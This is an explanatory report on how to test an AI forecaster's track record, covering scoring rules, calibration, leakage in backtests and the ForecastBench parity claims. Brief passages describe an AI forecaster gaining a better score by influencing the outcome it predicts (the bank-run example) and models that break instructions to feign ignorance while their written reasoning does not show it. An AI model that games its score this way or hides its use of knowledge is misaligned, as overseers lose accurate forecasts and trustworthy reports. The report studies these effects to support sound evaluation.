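# Testing an AI forecaster's track record before relying on it, and what happens when its predictions change events

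## What a track record measures

An AI forecaster is a computer system that answers a question about the future with a probability. Many are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, with added software that has the model search at length for evidence before it gives a number. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the author asked a commercial system for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system ran for five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and answered 7%. A second company's system gave 8.8%, and a skilled human forecaster gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could be making the same mistake, and nobody can check before 2040.

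Before relying on an AI forecaster, people can check how the same system did on questions that already have answers. Its track record is the set of its past predictions, together with their outcomes and scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in 2026 AI models roughly matched superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records, on a public test named ForecastBench. That made how far to trust such a record a practical question.

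Suppose a flood agency has run an AI system for a year without acting on its forecasts. On 100 occasions when a river was high, the system gave a probability that the water would pass the flood mark within a week, and staff recorded whether it did. This morning the system gives an 80% chance for a river that runs through a town. The staff would have said 40%. Barriers and overtime crews cost money, and a needless callout makes the next warning less credible. Should the agency rely on the system's forecast?

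The US National Hurricane Center first used AI-based models in real-time operations during the 2025 season. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that the models were thoroughly verified and tested before any operational use. After the season, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared the models' forecasts with the storms' actual paths. Google DeepMind's model was slightly more accurate than the center's official forecasts of Atlantic storm positions 12 to 72 hours ahead. The error in a position forecast can be measured in nautical miles. Probability forecasts are harder to score, because a river that doesn't flood does not prove an 80% forecast of flooding wrong.

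### Scoring a probability

In this report, a forecast is a probability for an event described precisely enough that people can later agree on whether it happened. The question resolves once they can settle that, and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions, and lower is better. An 80% forecast that a river will flood scores 0.04 if it floods and 0.64 if it does not.

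The Brier score is named after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) added the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both "rain" and "no rain", so the original scale runs from 0 to 2, twice the range now usual for yes-or-no questions. Ten rain forecasts in the paper scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

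A common alternative is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better. The two rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments, compares a forecaster who says 99% with one who says 99.9%. If the event happens, the bolder forecaster scores less than 0.01 higher. If it does not, the scores are −4.6 and −6.9. The Brier scores for the same two misses are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998. An agency that fears confident misses most therefore has reason to look at both rules. Developers also train large language models by minimizing the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative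 predictions with proper scoring rules*.

Some simpler rules reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. Brier worried about forecasters who study the scoring rule instead of the weather, a habit he called "playing the system". In an example from Metaculus, the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to the correct outcome, and the question is whether a fair die will land on six. The honest answer of 17% earns 0.72 on average, while 5% earns 0.80, so a forecaster who wants a high score should understate the chance. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probabilities they believe.

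Two lines of algebra show that the Brier score qualifies. Let p be the event's true probability and x the probability that the forecaster states. The expected penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²

= (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term in the second line is zero when x equals p and positive otherwise. The second term does not contain x, so the forecast cannot change it. The forecaster therefore expects the lowest penalty by honestly reporting p. With p at 80%, a forecaster who says 80% expects a penalty of 0.16, and one who says 95% to sound more decisive expects 0.1825. If the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square, the forecaster would do best to say 100% whenever the chance is above one half and 0% whenever it is below. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, asks students to prove this.

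Properness gives a forecaster a reason to report its estimates faithfully, but it doesn't make those estimates good. The agency has to look at the forecaster's record to judge how good they are.

### Calibration and information

Many people first check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Cangialosi and colleagues checked the calibration of the Hurricane Center's human forecasters, who in 2025 made 664 forecasts of whether an area of disturbed Atlantic weather would become a tropical cyclone. The two-day forecasts were generally well calibrated, but when the forecasters gave chances of 70 to 90%, storms formed somewhat more often than predicted.

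Calibration is useful, but a calibrated forecaster can still provide almost no information. In the flood agency example, suppose the river passed its mark on 50 of the 100 occasions. Forecaster A gave a 50% chance of a flood every time. Forecaster B gave 80% on 50 occasions, 40 of which ended in a flood, and 20% on the other 50, 10 of which did. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only B's forecasts help the agency tell a dangerous week from a safe one. A's Brier score is 0.25, since every forecast misses by one half. B's is 0.16, the average of 80 forecasts on the right side of even odds, which score 0.04 each, and 20 on the wrong side, which score 0.64 each.

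The Brier score can register this difference because it combines several quantities. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated them in 1973, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Sort the forecasts into groups, one for each probability that the forecaster used. Then

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the squared gap between the probability stated for a group and the frequency of floods in that group, averaged over all the forecasts. Resolution, which is unrelated to a question's resolving, is the squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, averaged in the same way. It is large when the forecaster has separated likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. It is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency,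 here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

For B, the frequencies of 80% and 20% each lie 0.3 from the overall 50%, so resolution is 0.3², or 0.09, and the sum is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16. A has a single group, so its resolution is zero. Forecaster C sorts the occasions exactly as B does but predicts 95% and 5%.

| Forecaster | Probabilities stated | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
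|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| B | 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| C | 95% or 5% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 | −0.64 |

C is overconfident, so its logarithmic score is almost the same as A's. But C is far more useful than A, because the agency can use the record to correct C's overconfidence, for example by reading C's 95% as 80%. Relabeling A's forecasts would not improve them. Foster and Hart (2022) prove in *Calibeating* that a user can make this kind of correction as the forecasts arrive, by replacing each one with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same number. In the long run, this removes the calibration error from the Brier score and leaves the forecaster's sorting intact, whatever pattern the weather follows.

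Foster and Hart also rely on a result that Foster and Rakesh Vohra published in 1998. It shows that a randomized procedure can guarantee calibrated forecasts in the long run without any knowledge of the subject. Foster and Hart and *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) both conclude from this that calibration alone is not enough to distinguish an expert from an uninformed procedure. Foster and Hart recommend testing experts by the Brier score.

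The split can mislead when a system never gives the same probability twice, as may happen if it answers 7% to one question and 8.8% to the next. Every group then holds one forecast, the frequency in each is 0 or 1, and any forecaster gets the highest possible resolution. Analysts usually avoid this by pooling nearby probabilities, such as those from 70 to 80%, though the result then depends a little on where they set the boundaries between groups.

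Uncertainty is the part that most often misleads people who compare scores. If only 5 of the 100 occasions had ended in a flood, a forecaster who said 5% every time would have scored 0.0475, far better than B, without being able to tell which weeks were more likely to flood. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about simpler tallies, arguing that getting 85% of questions right means nothing until one knows how hard they were. ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty and reports an index on which 50% corresponds to an uninformed guess, according to the research organization Epoch AI. The Hurricane Center has long accounted for difficulty by comparing its errors with those of a simple statistical model based on past storms and the current storm's recent behavior. In 2025 the center's errors in predicting the strength of Atlantic storms three to five days ahead were 40 to 50% above their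 five-year average, but the simple model's errors rose by up to 90%. The storms had been harder to predict, and relative to the simple model, the center's skill stayed close to its best ever.

### From past scores to the next forecast

Deferring to a forecaster means adopting its probability, or acting on it, in place of one's own judgment. The flood agency would defer if it replaced its staff's 40% with the system's 80%, or if it sent out the crews because of the 80%. Suppose it raises barriers whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 60%. If it had deferred to A all year, it would never have raised them, whereas if it had deferred to B, it would have raised them 50 times, 40 of them before a flood, and missed 10 other floods. The year's record would be even more useful if the staff had written down their own probabilities on the same 100 occasions, because the agency is choosing this morning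 between the staff's forecast and the system's but has scores only for the system.

All of this applies to a system that gives probabilities, but a recommendation such as "raise the barriers" cannot be scored in the same way. If the agency follows the advice and the town stays dry, nobody observes what would have happened without the barriers, so there is no single outcome against which to score the recommendation. The computer scientist John McCarthy separated forecasts from decisions in a 1956 paper about paying a weatherman. McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter that the client's payoff depended on the weather and the client's action, while the weatherman's pay depended on the weather and the probabilities he had assigned to it. The client could therefore score the forecast without judging what would have happened under other actions. Scoring advice requires that judgment, as well as a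 view of how much a dry town is worth. An adviser can still build a limited track record by stating the probabilities behind its recommendations, but the scores measure only those probabilities.

Even with a pure forecaster, relying on past scores requires two assumptions. The first is that future questions will resemble past ones. If B's 100 occasions all followed ordinary rain and this morning's danger comes from a cracked dam, the 40 floods out of 50 are weak evidence that the new 80% is accurate. The system must also resemble the one that was scored, and a developer may have replaced last year's model. Sometimes the assumption holds up well. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that DeepMind's hurricane model was again the most accurate on storm tracks in the 2026 season, when the storms were new but the kind of question was the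 same.

It can also be too convenient to doubt that a new question resembles the ones a forecaster was tested on. The Astral Codex Ten essay trusts AI forecasters on elections and wars, where they have long records, but is less sure of them on slow changes across a whole society. Two systems put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI development, a cause the essay's author supports, at 1% and 2.2%. The essay sets these forecasts aside as outside the systems' tested range, and admits that this looks bad. The reason may be sound, but anyone who dislikes a forecast could give it, so it helps to decide which questions count as similar before seeing the answer.

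The other assumption is that the forecast does not affect the outcome. McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956, stipulating that neither the forecaster nor the client "can influence the predicted event". *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes the passage and observes that most work on scoring rules since then has assumed the same. The assumption is safe when forecasting the height of a river upstream of the town, but it fails when forecasting whether the town will flood. If an 80% forecast leads the town to put up barriers that prevent the flood, the forecast receives a penalty of 0.64 even though the warning was useful.

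Properness depends on this assumption too. In the algebra above, the forecaster could not change the term p(1 − p) because p was fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money, so p changes with x. The forecaster can then lower its expected penalty by pushing p toward 0 or 1, where events are easier to predict, and the most accurate prediction may no longer earn the best score.

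## Testing on past events and testing on live ones

The flood agency spent a year building its record through a live test, in which the system made its forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. A backtest is faster because it uses questions that have already resolved. The developer withholds the outcomes, collects the system's forecasts and scores them the same day. Several well-known claims that AI matches skilled human forecasters rest on backtests. Withholding the outcomes is hard, because information about them can reach the system through its training, its searches or even the choice of questions. This leakage makes a system look more accurate than it is.

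### Running a backtest

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, built a backtest named FABench. They first chose one forecast date, July 1, 2026, for all 287 questions. One question is whether the first official estimate of UK economic growth in the second quarter of 2026 would exceed 0.6%, the first estimate for the previous quarter. The second quarter had ended by July 1, but the statistics office published the estimate on August 13, so a forecaster on July 1 could not have looked it up. Wang and colleagues set such thresholds by a fixed rule from earlier data, so that the outcome could not influence the question.

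Wang and colleagues then needed models that had not learned the outcomes in training, so they chose ones with a training cutoff (the date of the latest text a model learns from) before July 1. To check, they had the models answer without search. The best did only slightly better than a forecaster who always says 50%, so none seems to have known the outcomes.

The models could also search for evidence, but only if it was published before July 1. Part of it came from an archive of about 20 million news pages saved before that date. The rest came from the live web, where a separate model read each page and withheld it if it contained later information or if its timing was unclear. This screening model saw neither the question nor the answer and withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. Each system then gave its probabilities, and Wang and colleagues computed the Brier score.

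A backtest usually also needs a reference forecast, and nobody can collect a new one afterward. People asked today about UK growth in the spring of 2026 may already know the figure. Wang and colleagues therefore used past prices from Polymarket, a site where people bet money on future events. They took prices from just before July 1 for the 54 questions that had a matching market.

Some designers restrict the evidence more tightly. *FutureSim* (2026) replays dated news articles in order and disables web search. This removes the main source of leaks, but the system can find only what the designers collected, while a deployed system could search the whole web.

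### How models learn outcomes in training

Developers publish training cutoffs to tell users how current a model is, but the dates are only approximate. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when President Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that no meeting was on record. When they told it beforehand that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. The two governments did not announce the meeting until November 8, after the stated October cutoff. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have guessed the date, since newspapers were discussing a November visit in October.

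A model can also receive newer information after its main training, for example in the standing instructions that a developer attaches to every conversation. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two months after the model's cutoff. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months between the stated cutoff and the test events, or treating the model's release date as the cutoff.

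Either precaution leaves few past questions for the newest models. It would be convenient if researchers could use older questions and tell the model to pretend not to know the answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tried this with nine models and 477 questions from Metaculus. Of these, 201 had resolved before any of the models' cutoffs, so the models had probably met the answers in training. The others resolved after all the cutoffs. If the instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023 had worked, the models would have scored about equally well on both sets. It closed 48% of the gap between them and left 52%. (The 52% is a share of that gap, not a difference in Brier scores.)

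Human forecasters on Metaculus scored about the same on both sets, 0.232 and 0.243, so the gap probably didn't arise because the later questions were harder. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last three months of 2024, a period before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, even though GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that were new to both. Some of DeepSeek's advantage may have come from general knowledge of late 2024 rather than knowledge of the outcomes, but its instructions prohibited using either.

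Reading the models' written reasoning would not have exposed the problem. On the older questions, more than 98% of the reasoning didn't mention anything after the pretended cutoff. The models with the most training in step-by-step reasoning mentioned later events least and had the largest gaps.

A faint memory of the outcome is enough to distort a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as a pull on the forecast. If p is the honest forecast, y the outcome and w the strength of the pull, the model states

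(1 − w)p + wy.

If a leak moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth, the forecast's error is 1 − w times what it would have been without the leak, and its Brier score is (1 − w)² times what it would have been. Moving the forecast halfway therefore cuts the score to a quarter, which gives 75% of the improvement that knowing the answer would. For example, a 40% forecast for a flood that happened scores 0.36, and a leak that moves it halfway to the truth, to 70%, cuts the score to 0.09.

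Zhang and Stadie tested the idea by deliberately leaking outcomes to a model. They trained two copies of the model on the same news-style documents about 988 questions, except that only one copy's documents included the outcomes. A single revealing document per question improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063.

Zhang and Stadie show that a common check for leakage, whether a model does better on questions from before its cutoff than on later ones, is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorized the outcomes. Four of the models still did significantly better on the older of these questions, by as much as 0.061. A model's training data is more relevant to events near its cutoff, so its accuracy declines on later questions even when nothing has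 leaked.

A tester can separate the two effects by looking for a sudden jump at the cutoff date, or by comparing the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie made such comparisons on recent models and found one sign of leakage. GPT-5.5's advantage over live forecasts from related models dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. They found no significant leakage in the other models whose raw scores had looked suspicious, though their tests could have missed effects below roughly 0.05 to 0.1.

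### How searches and question sets reveal outcomes

A system with web access can look up the outcome of a past event even if it doesn't remember it. Search engines can restrict results by date, but the filters use a page's recorded date, and many pages change after publication. Later events can also affect how old pages are ranked. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, they got articles about US politics, although the date became strongly associated with politics only after January 6, 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology.

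El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how common this is. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they set Google's date filter to the day the question opened and fetched about 100 pages. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained later information that strongly pointed to the answer, and for 41% at least one page stated the answer outright. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%.

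One question, opened in 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a 2016 article with nothing recent in its text, but the "related articles" section beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another question asked about a war between the United States and Iran by 2024. The filter let through a timeline of the conflict up to 2025, which settled the question because it listed no war.

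El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. The model scored 0.242 when given only pages free of later information, barely better than always saying 50%, and 0.108 when given the pages with strong leaks. Leakage can therefore give an impressive score to a system with almost no skill at forecasting the test questions.

Developers now combine several defenses against leaks. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) filters search results by date, has a model screen them for leaks, applies the same date limit to its data tools and blocks the websites used to settle the questions. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 61 past questions with and without screening. Screening lowered their scores by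 25 to 37 points on a 100-point scale.

That drop may be partly overstated, because Chai and colleagues' screening model had access to the answers. Wang and colleagues object that such a screen can remove a legitimate early forecast just because it proved right, as happened with a prediction of award nominations published two days before the announcement. Screening can also make a backtest too easy. Paleka and colleagues point out that an article may have supported the wrong answer until its publisher updated it. The screen removes the updated page, so the system never sees evidence that would have misled it at the time.

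Even if neither the model nor its search results contain information from after the forecast date, the choice of questions can reveal answers. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher assembling a backtest in 2025 might include that question because it had resolved. But the queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 the question could have resolved only as "no". A system that knows when the backtest takes place can deduce the answer without knowing anything about the queen's health.

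Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way. In another dataset, by Zhengwei Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for a forecaster who knew they had resolved by August 2024. Testers can avoid this problem by including a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

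Questions written afterward from news reports have a different flaw. They can reveal their answers, because news mostly covers things that happened. One question in a dataset by Hui Dai and colleagues is whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask this beforehand. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly. FABench's fixed thresholds help avoid this problem, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their other questions were written with the outcomes visible.

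### Two backtests against human forecasters

In September 2024, Phan, Zeng and colleagues described a bot built on GPT-4o as "superhuman" in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*. They assumed the model's knowledge cutoff was October 2023, limited its searches by date and had it forecast 177 events from Metaculus. It got 87.7% of them right, and the Metaculus crowd got 87.0%. The Brier scores were 0.0934 for the bot and 0.0952 for the crowd, but the bot came out ahead only after recalibration, which adjusts all its probabilities by one formula. Its score before that was 0.0999. In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, FutureSearch asks whether the bot would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had received the same correction. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and declares the conflict of interest, but the objection is sound.

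Information about later events probably also leaked into the backtest. In *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter limited Google's results to before October 2023 and searched for "Israel attack on Iran", the subject of one of the test questions. The first result was an article dated August 2022 that included updates from April 2024. The discussion also quotes Halawi, who found that GPT-4o had information that Mike Johnson had become speaker of the US House in late October 2023, the subject of a Metaculus question.

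Halawi ran the bot's published code on 324 questions that had opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195, worse than the crowd's 0.141. One participant reasonably wanted someone to check this replication too. But the bot trailed by 0.054, thirty times its original lead, and harder questions can't explain the gap, because the crowd answered the same ones.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) took more precautions in *AIA Forecaster*. Their system, developed at the investment firm Bridgewater, runs ten separate searches and forecasts for each question. A supervising model then investigates the disagreements, and a formula corrects the combined probability by moving it away from 50%. In a backtest on ForecastBench questions, the system scored 0.1076 and superforecasters scored 0.1110 (lower is better), a statistical tie. Alur and colleagues took the strength of this correction from earlier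 research instead of tuning it to these questions. They also applied the correction to the superforecasters' forecasts, at the strength that suited those forecasts best, and the system kept its slight lead.

Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of the search results contained leaked information. If each question drew on 40 results and the leaks fell at random, about half of the questions would have at least one. The effect on the score is more informative, and it appears to be small. Without the supervisor and the final correction, the system scored 0.1159, and removing every response that a checking model flagged as a possible leak changed this only to 0.1161. However, the checking model had missed 9 of the 25 leaks that people found in a sample of 502 responses, so some leaks probably remained.

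A live test avoids the problem, and in August 2025 Alur and colleagues ran the system on open prediction markets. By August 26, 64 of the markets had closed. The system scored 0.1002 on them and the market prices scored 0.1111, but 64 questions are too few to show which was more accurate. The live test makes it unlikely that the system's skill came mostly from leakage. It did not include superforecasters, so it could not confirm that the system had tied with them. In a larger backtest of 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, the market prices were more accurate, scoring 0.1106 to the system's 0.1258.

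### What each kind of test costs

Despite these problems, developers have good reasons to run backtests. Wang and colleagues could test eight models on the same 287 questions with four levels of access to information, and score roughly 9,000 forecasts without waiting for events to happen. They found that search helped every model and that the models that read the most pages tended to gain the most. Using many questions also makes it easier to detect small improvements. Alur and colleagues found that averaging ten forecasts lowered the Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140, which is a worthwhile improvement but too small to detect on 64 live questions.

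Careful backtests can also predict live results. Chai and colleagues report that scores in their screened backtest correlated strongly with scores on FutureX, a live benchmark with new questions every week. The system they developed using the backtest ranked first on FutureX's eight-week leaderboard as of June 17, 2026. It might have ranked well without the backtest, but the correlation suggests that the backtest measured real forecasting ability. Zhang and Stadie argue that researchers can keep using backtests if they have one trustworthy outside comparison for estimating the leakage. Li and colleagues, however, advise against any test on events from before a model's cutoff.

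Live tests are slow. The Forecasting Research Institute lists a system on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after submission, and on a preliminary one after about 10 days. A short test can include only questions that resolve soon. The 64 markets in Alur and colleagues' live test all closed within 11 days of the first forecasts. For the many other markets, which were still open, the researchers could measure only how close the system came to the market price, which measures agreement rather than accuracy.

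Systems also change while their questions are pending. Cassi AI, whose system ranked first on ForecastBench in July 2026, had changed how it gathers and organizes information since January. By the time a two-year question resolves, the developer may have long since replaced the system that made the forecast.

Live tests need strict deadlines too, because a late forecast on a live question amounts to a backtest. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports results for two systems whose forecasts were submitted to ForecastBench on August 31. By September 16, 229 questions had resolved. The paper excludes three other systems from the results because they missed the deadline and could have looked up the answers.

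A sensible compromise is to develop a system with backtests and then confirm the final version live, as Paleka and colleagues recommend.

### What to fix in advance

A track record helps the flood agency only if it belongs to the system the agency will use, and the name of the underlying model is not enough to identify that system. In Alur and colleagues' live test, the same forecaster scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it, which is far worse than always saying 50%. A vendor that changes the search provider, the prompts or the number of forecasts it averages may therefore be selling a different forecaster under the same name. Before the test, the agency and the vendor should write down the exact model version, the prompts, the tools and any correction applied to the final probability.

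They should also agree on how questions will resolve, including which source counts and what happens if it publishes late or revises its figures. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1 to 5% when an AI search tool determines the outcomes. If a system gives a 95% probability to an event that happens, but the tool records that it didn't, the penalty is 0.9025 instead of 0.0025. Such errors on 2% of questions would add 0.018 to the average penalty, five times the difference between AIA Forecaster and the superforecasters.

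Testers also need a rule for scoring questions that a system skips. In FABench, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined some questions, mostly political ones, and Wang and colleagues scored each system only on the questions it answered. This can make a system that avoids hard questions look better than it is. Suppose a system scores 0.10 on 80 questions and skips 20. If the testers count each skipped question as a 50% forecast, its score worsens to 0.13. Either rule may be defensible, but testers who choose between them after seeing the results can use that choice to decide which system ranks first.

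An agency can also avoid disputes over the standard of success by stating beforehand how large a difference in scores would change its decision. FutureSearch criticizes a 2024 study in which Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues compared language models with a human crowd on 31 questions. They counted two forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081, a margin that was not in their preregistration, the plan that researchers publish before they collect results. The crowd scored 0.19, so by this standard it was equivalent to someone who always forecasts 50% and scores 0.25.

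When the vendor upgrades the system, the agency should start a new record, which will be short at first. It can lengthen the record by running the new version on last year's 100 occasions, provided the version's training ended before them and the agency saved the river readings and weather forecasts as they stood each morning. Copies obtained later may differ. Paleka and colleagues give the example of the energy company Enron, which drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases no longer show the original figures, so a backtest that uses those databases gives the forecaster numbers nobody had at the time.

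## Whether a better score shows a better forecaster

The flood agency's system scored 0.16 over its 100 occasions. Suppose a second vendor offers a system that scored 0.045 in a live test in another country. The second system may have scored better because its questions were easier or because it was lucky.

### Adjusting for difficulty

Suppose rivers in the other country passed their flood marks on only 5% of the occasions. Always saying 5% would have scored 0.0475 there, so the second system barely improved on a constant guess. On the agency's own record, the best constant guess scores 0.25. A skill score compares each system with a reference forecast of this kind:

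skill score = 1 − (system's Brier score ÷ reference forecast's Brier score).

A perfect forecaster gets 100%, and one that only matches the reference gets 0%. The agency's system gets 36% and the second system gets 5%, which reverses the order of the raw scores.

The ratio becomes erratic when the reference forecast is almost perfect, because a tiny change in either score then changes the ratio a lot. Many researchers subtract one score from the other instead. By that measure, the agency's system beats its reference by 0.09, and the second system beats its own by 0.0025. Subtraction can't change the ranking of systems that answered the same questions, because it takes the same amount off every score. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) proves this and confirms it on 25 rounds of ForecastBench data. Subtraction is still useful because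 a result of zero means the system was only as accurate as its reference, such as a market price.

Many questions have no market price. Testers can then estimate each question's difficulty from the forecasters' own scores, by assuming that

score = forecaster's typical error + question's difficulty + chance,

and finding the values that best fit all the scores together. If forecasters who do well elsewhere do badly on a question, it counts as hard, and a poor score on it costs less. A forecaster's adjusted score is its average after subtracting each question's difficulty.

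This method can compare forecasters who never answered the same question. Suppose a group of people beat an old model by 0.03 in 2024, and a new model beats the same old model by 0.03 on different questions in 2026. The method rates the people and the new model as equal. That is right only if the old model was equally good both times, but a model's knowledge goes out of date. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) explains that ForecastBench therefore stops using a model to estimate difficulty once the model is more than a year past its training cutoff. Comparing forecasters two years apart then takes a chain of several models, and each comparison in the chain adds some error.

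Metaculus uses a peer score, which compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the question. If p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and q is the probability that another participant gave to it, the forecaster gets

100 × ln(p / q)

against that participant. The peer score is the average over all the other participants. A hard question lowers p and q alike, so its difficulty largely cancels. But a forecaster's peer score also rises when weak competitors join, so it is hard to compare between tournaments.

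The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, tested several scoring methods on simulated forecasters whose true ability it knew. According to Dominus, rankings by difficulty-adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with true ability, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for raw Brier scores.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

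*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test and reported that superforecasters had clearly beaten the best model then available (p < 0.001). The test has 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which software writes from regularly updated data such as share prices and conflict records. One was whether a swimmer would still hold a world record a month later. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would kill or injure at least 100 uniformed personnel by a certain date.

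Dataset questions and market questions each make up half of the score. ForecastBench estimates the difficulty of dataset questions from the forecasters' scores, as described above. For market questions, it uses the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the main leaderboard has a 50-day wait because a reliable estimate takes about that long. The preliminary leaderboard covers only dataset questions, and high early rankings there can be temporary. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on it, but by mid-April only one still did, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

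Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

On the index, the flood agency's score of 0.16 becomes 60%. The index is easier to read but not strictly proper, as Kučinskas and colleagues acknowledged in a correction. On a single question, it depends only on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards forecasts of 0% or 100%. Over hundreds of questions, this distortion becomes negligible.

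The index can also change without any change in the forecasts. ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of its current questions to each adjusted score before taking the square root, so everyone's index falls when the questions get harder. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 over four months of 2026, although they had made their forecasts in July 2024.

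In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, a first for an AI system. The institute warned that the comparison relied on extrapolation because its latest human forecasts dated from 2024.

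Eight days later, Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, replied with *Not So Fast*, which objects to comparing constantly improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. The age of those forecasts matters because the adjustment for difficulty is imperfect. The human sample is also small. Dominus counts 57 market questions and 521 dataset questions from that round that have resolved. Because the two types have equal weight, the 57 market questions determine half of the superforecasters' overall score.

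Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research has found that they do better in teams. About eight people answered each question, and the company says it normally uses at least 16. These are fair reasons not to treat the 2024 score as the best people can do. However, the benchmark uses the median of the group's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast. For a client choosing between an AI system and one superforecaster, the benchmark is therefore a harder test of the AI than necessary.

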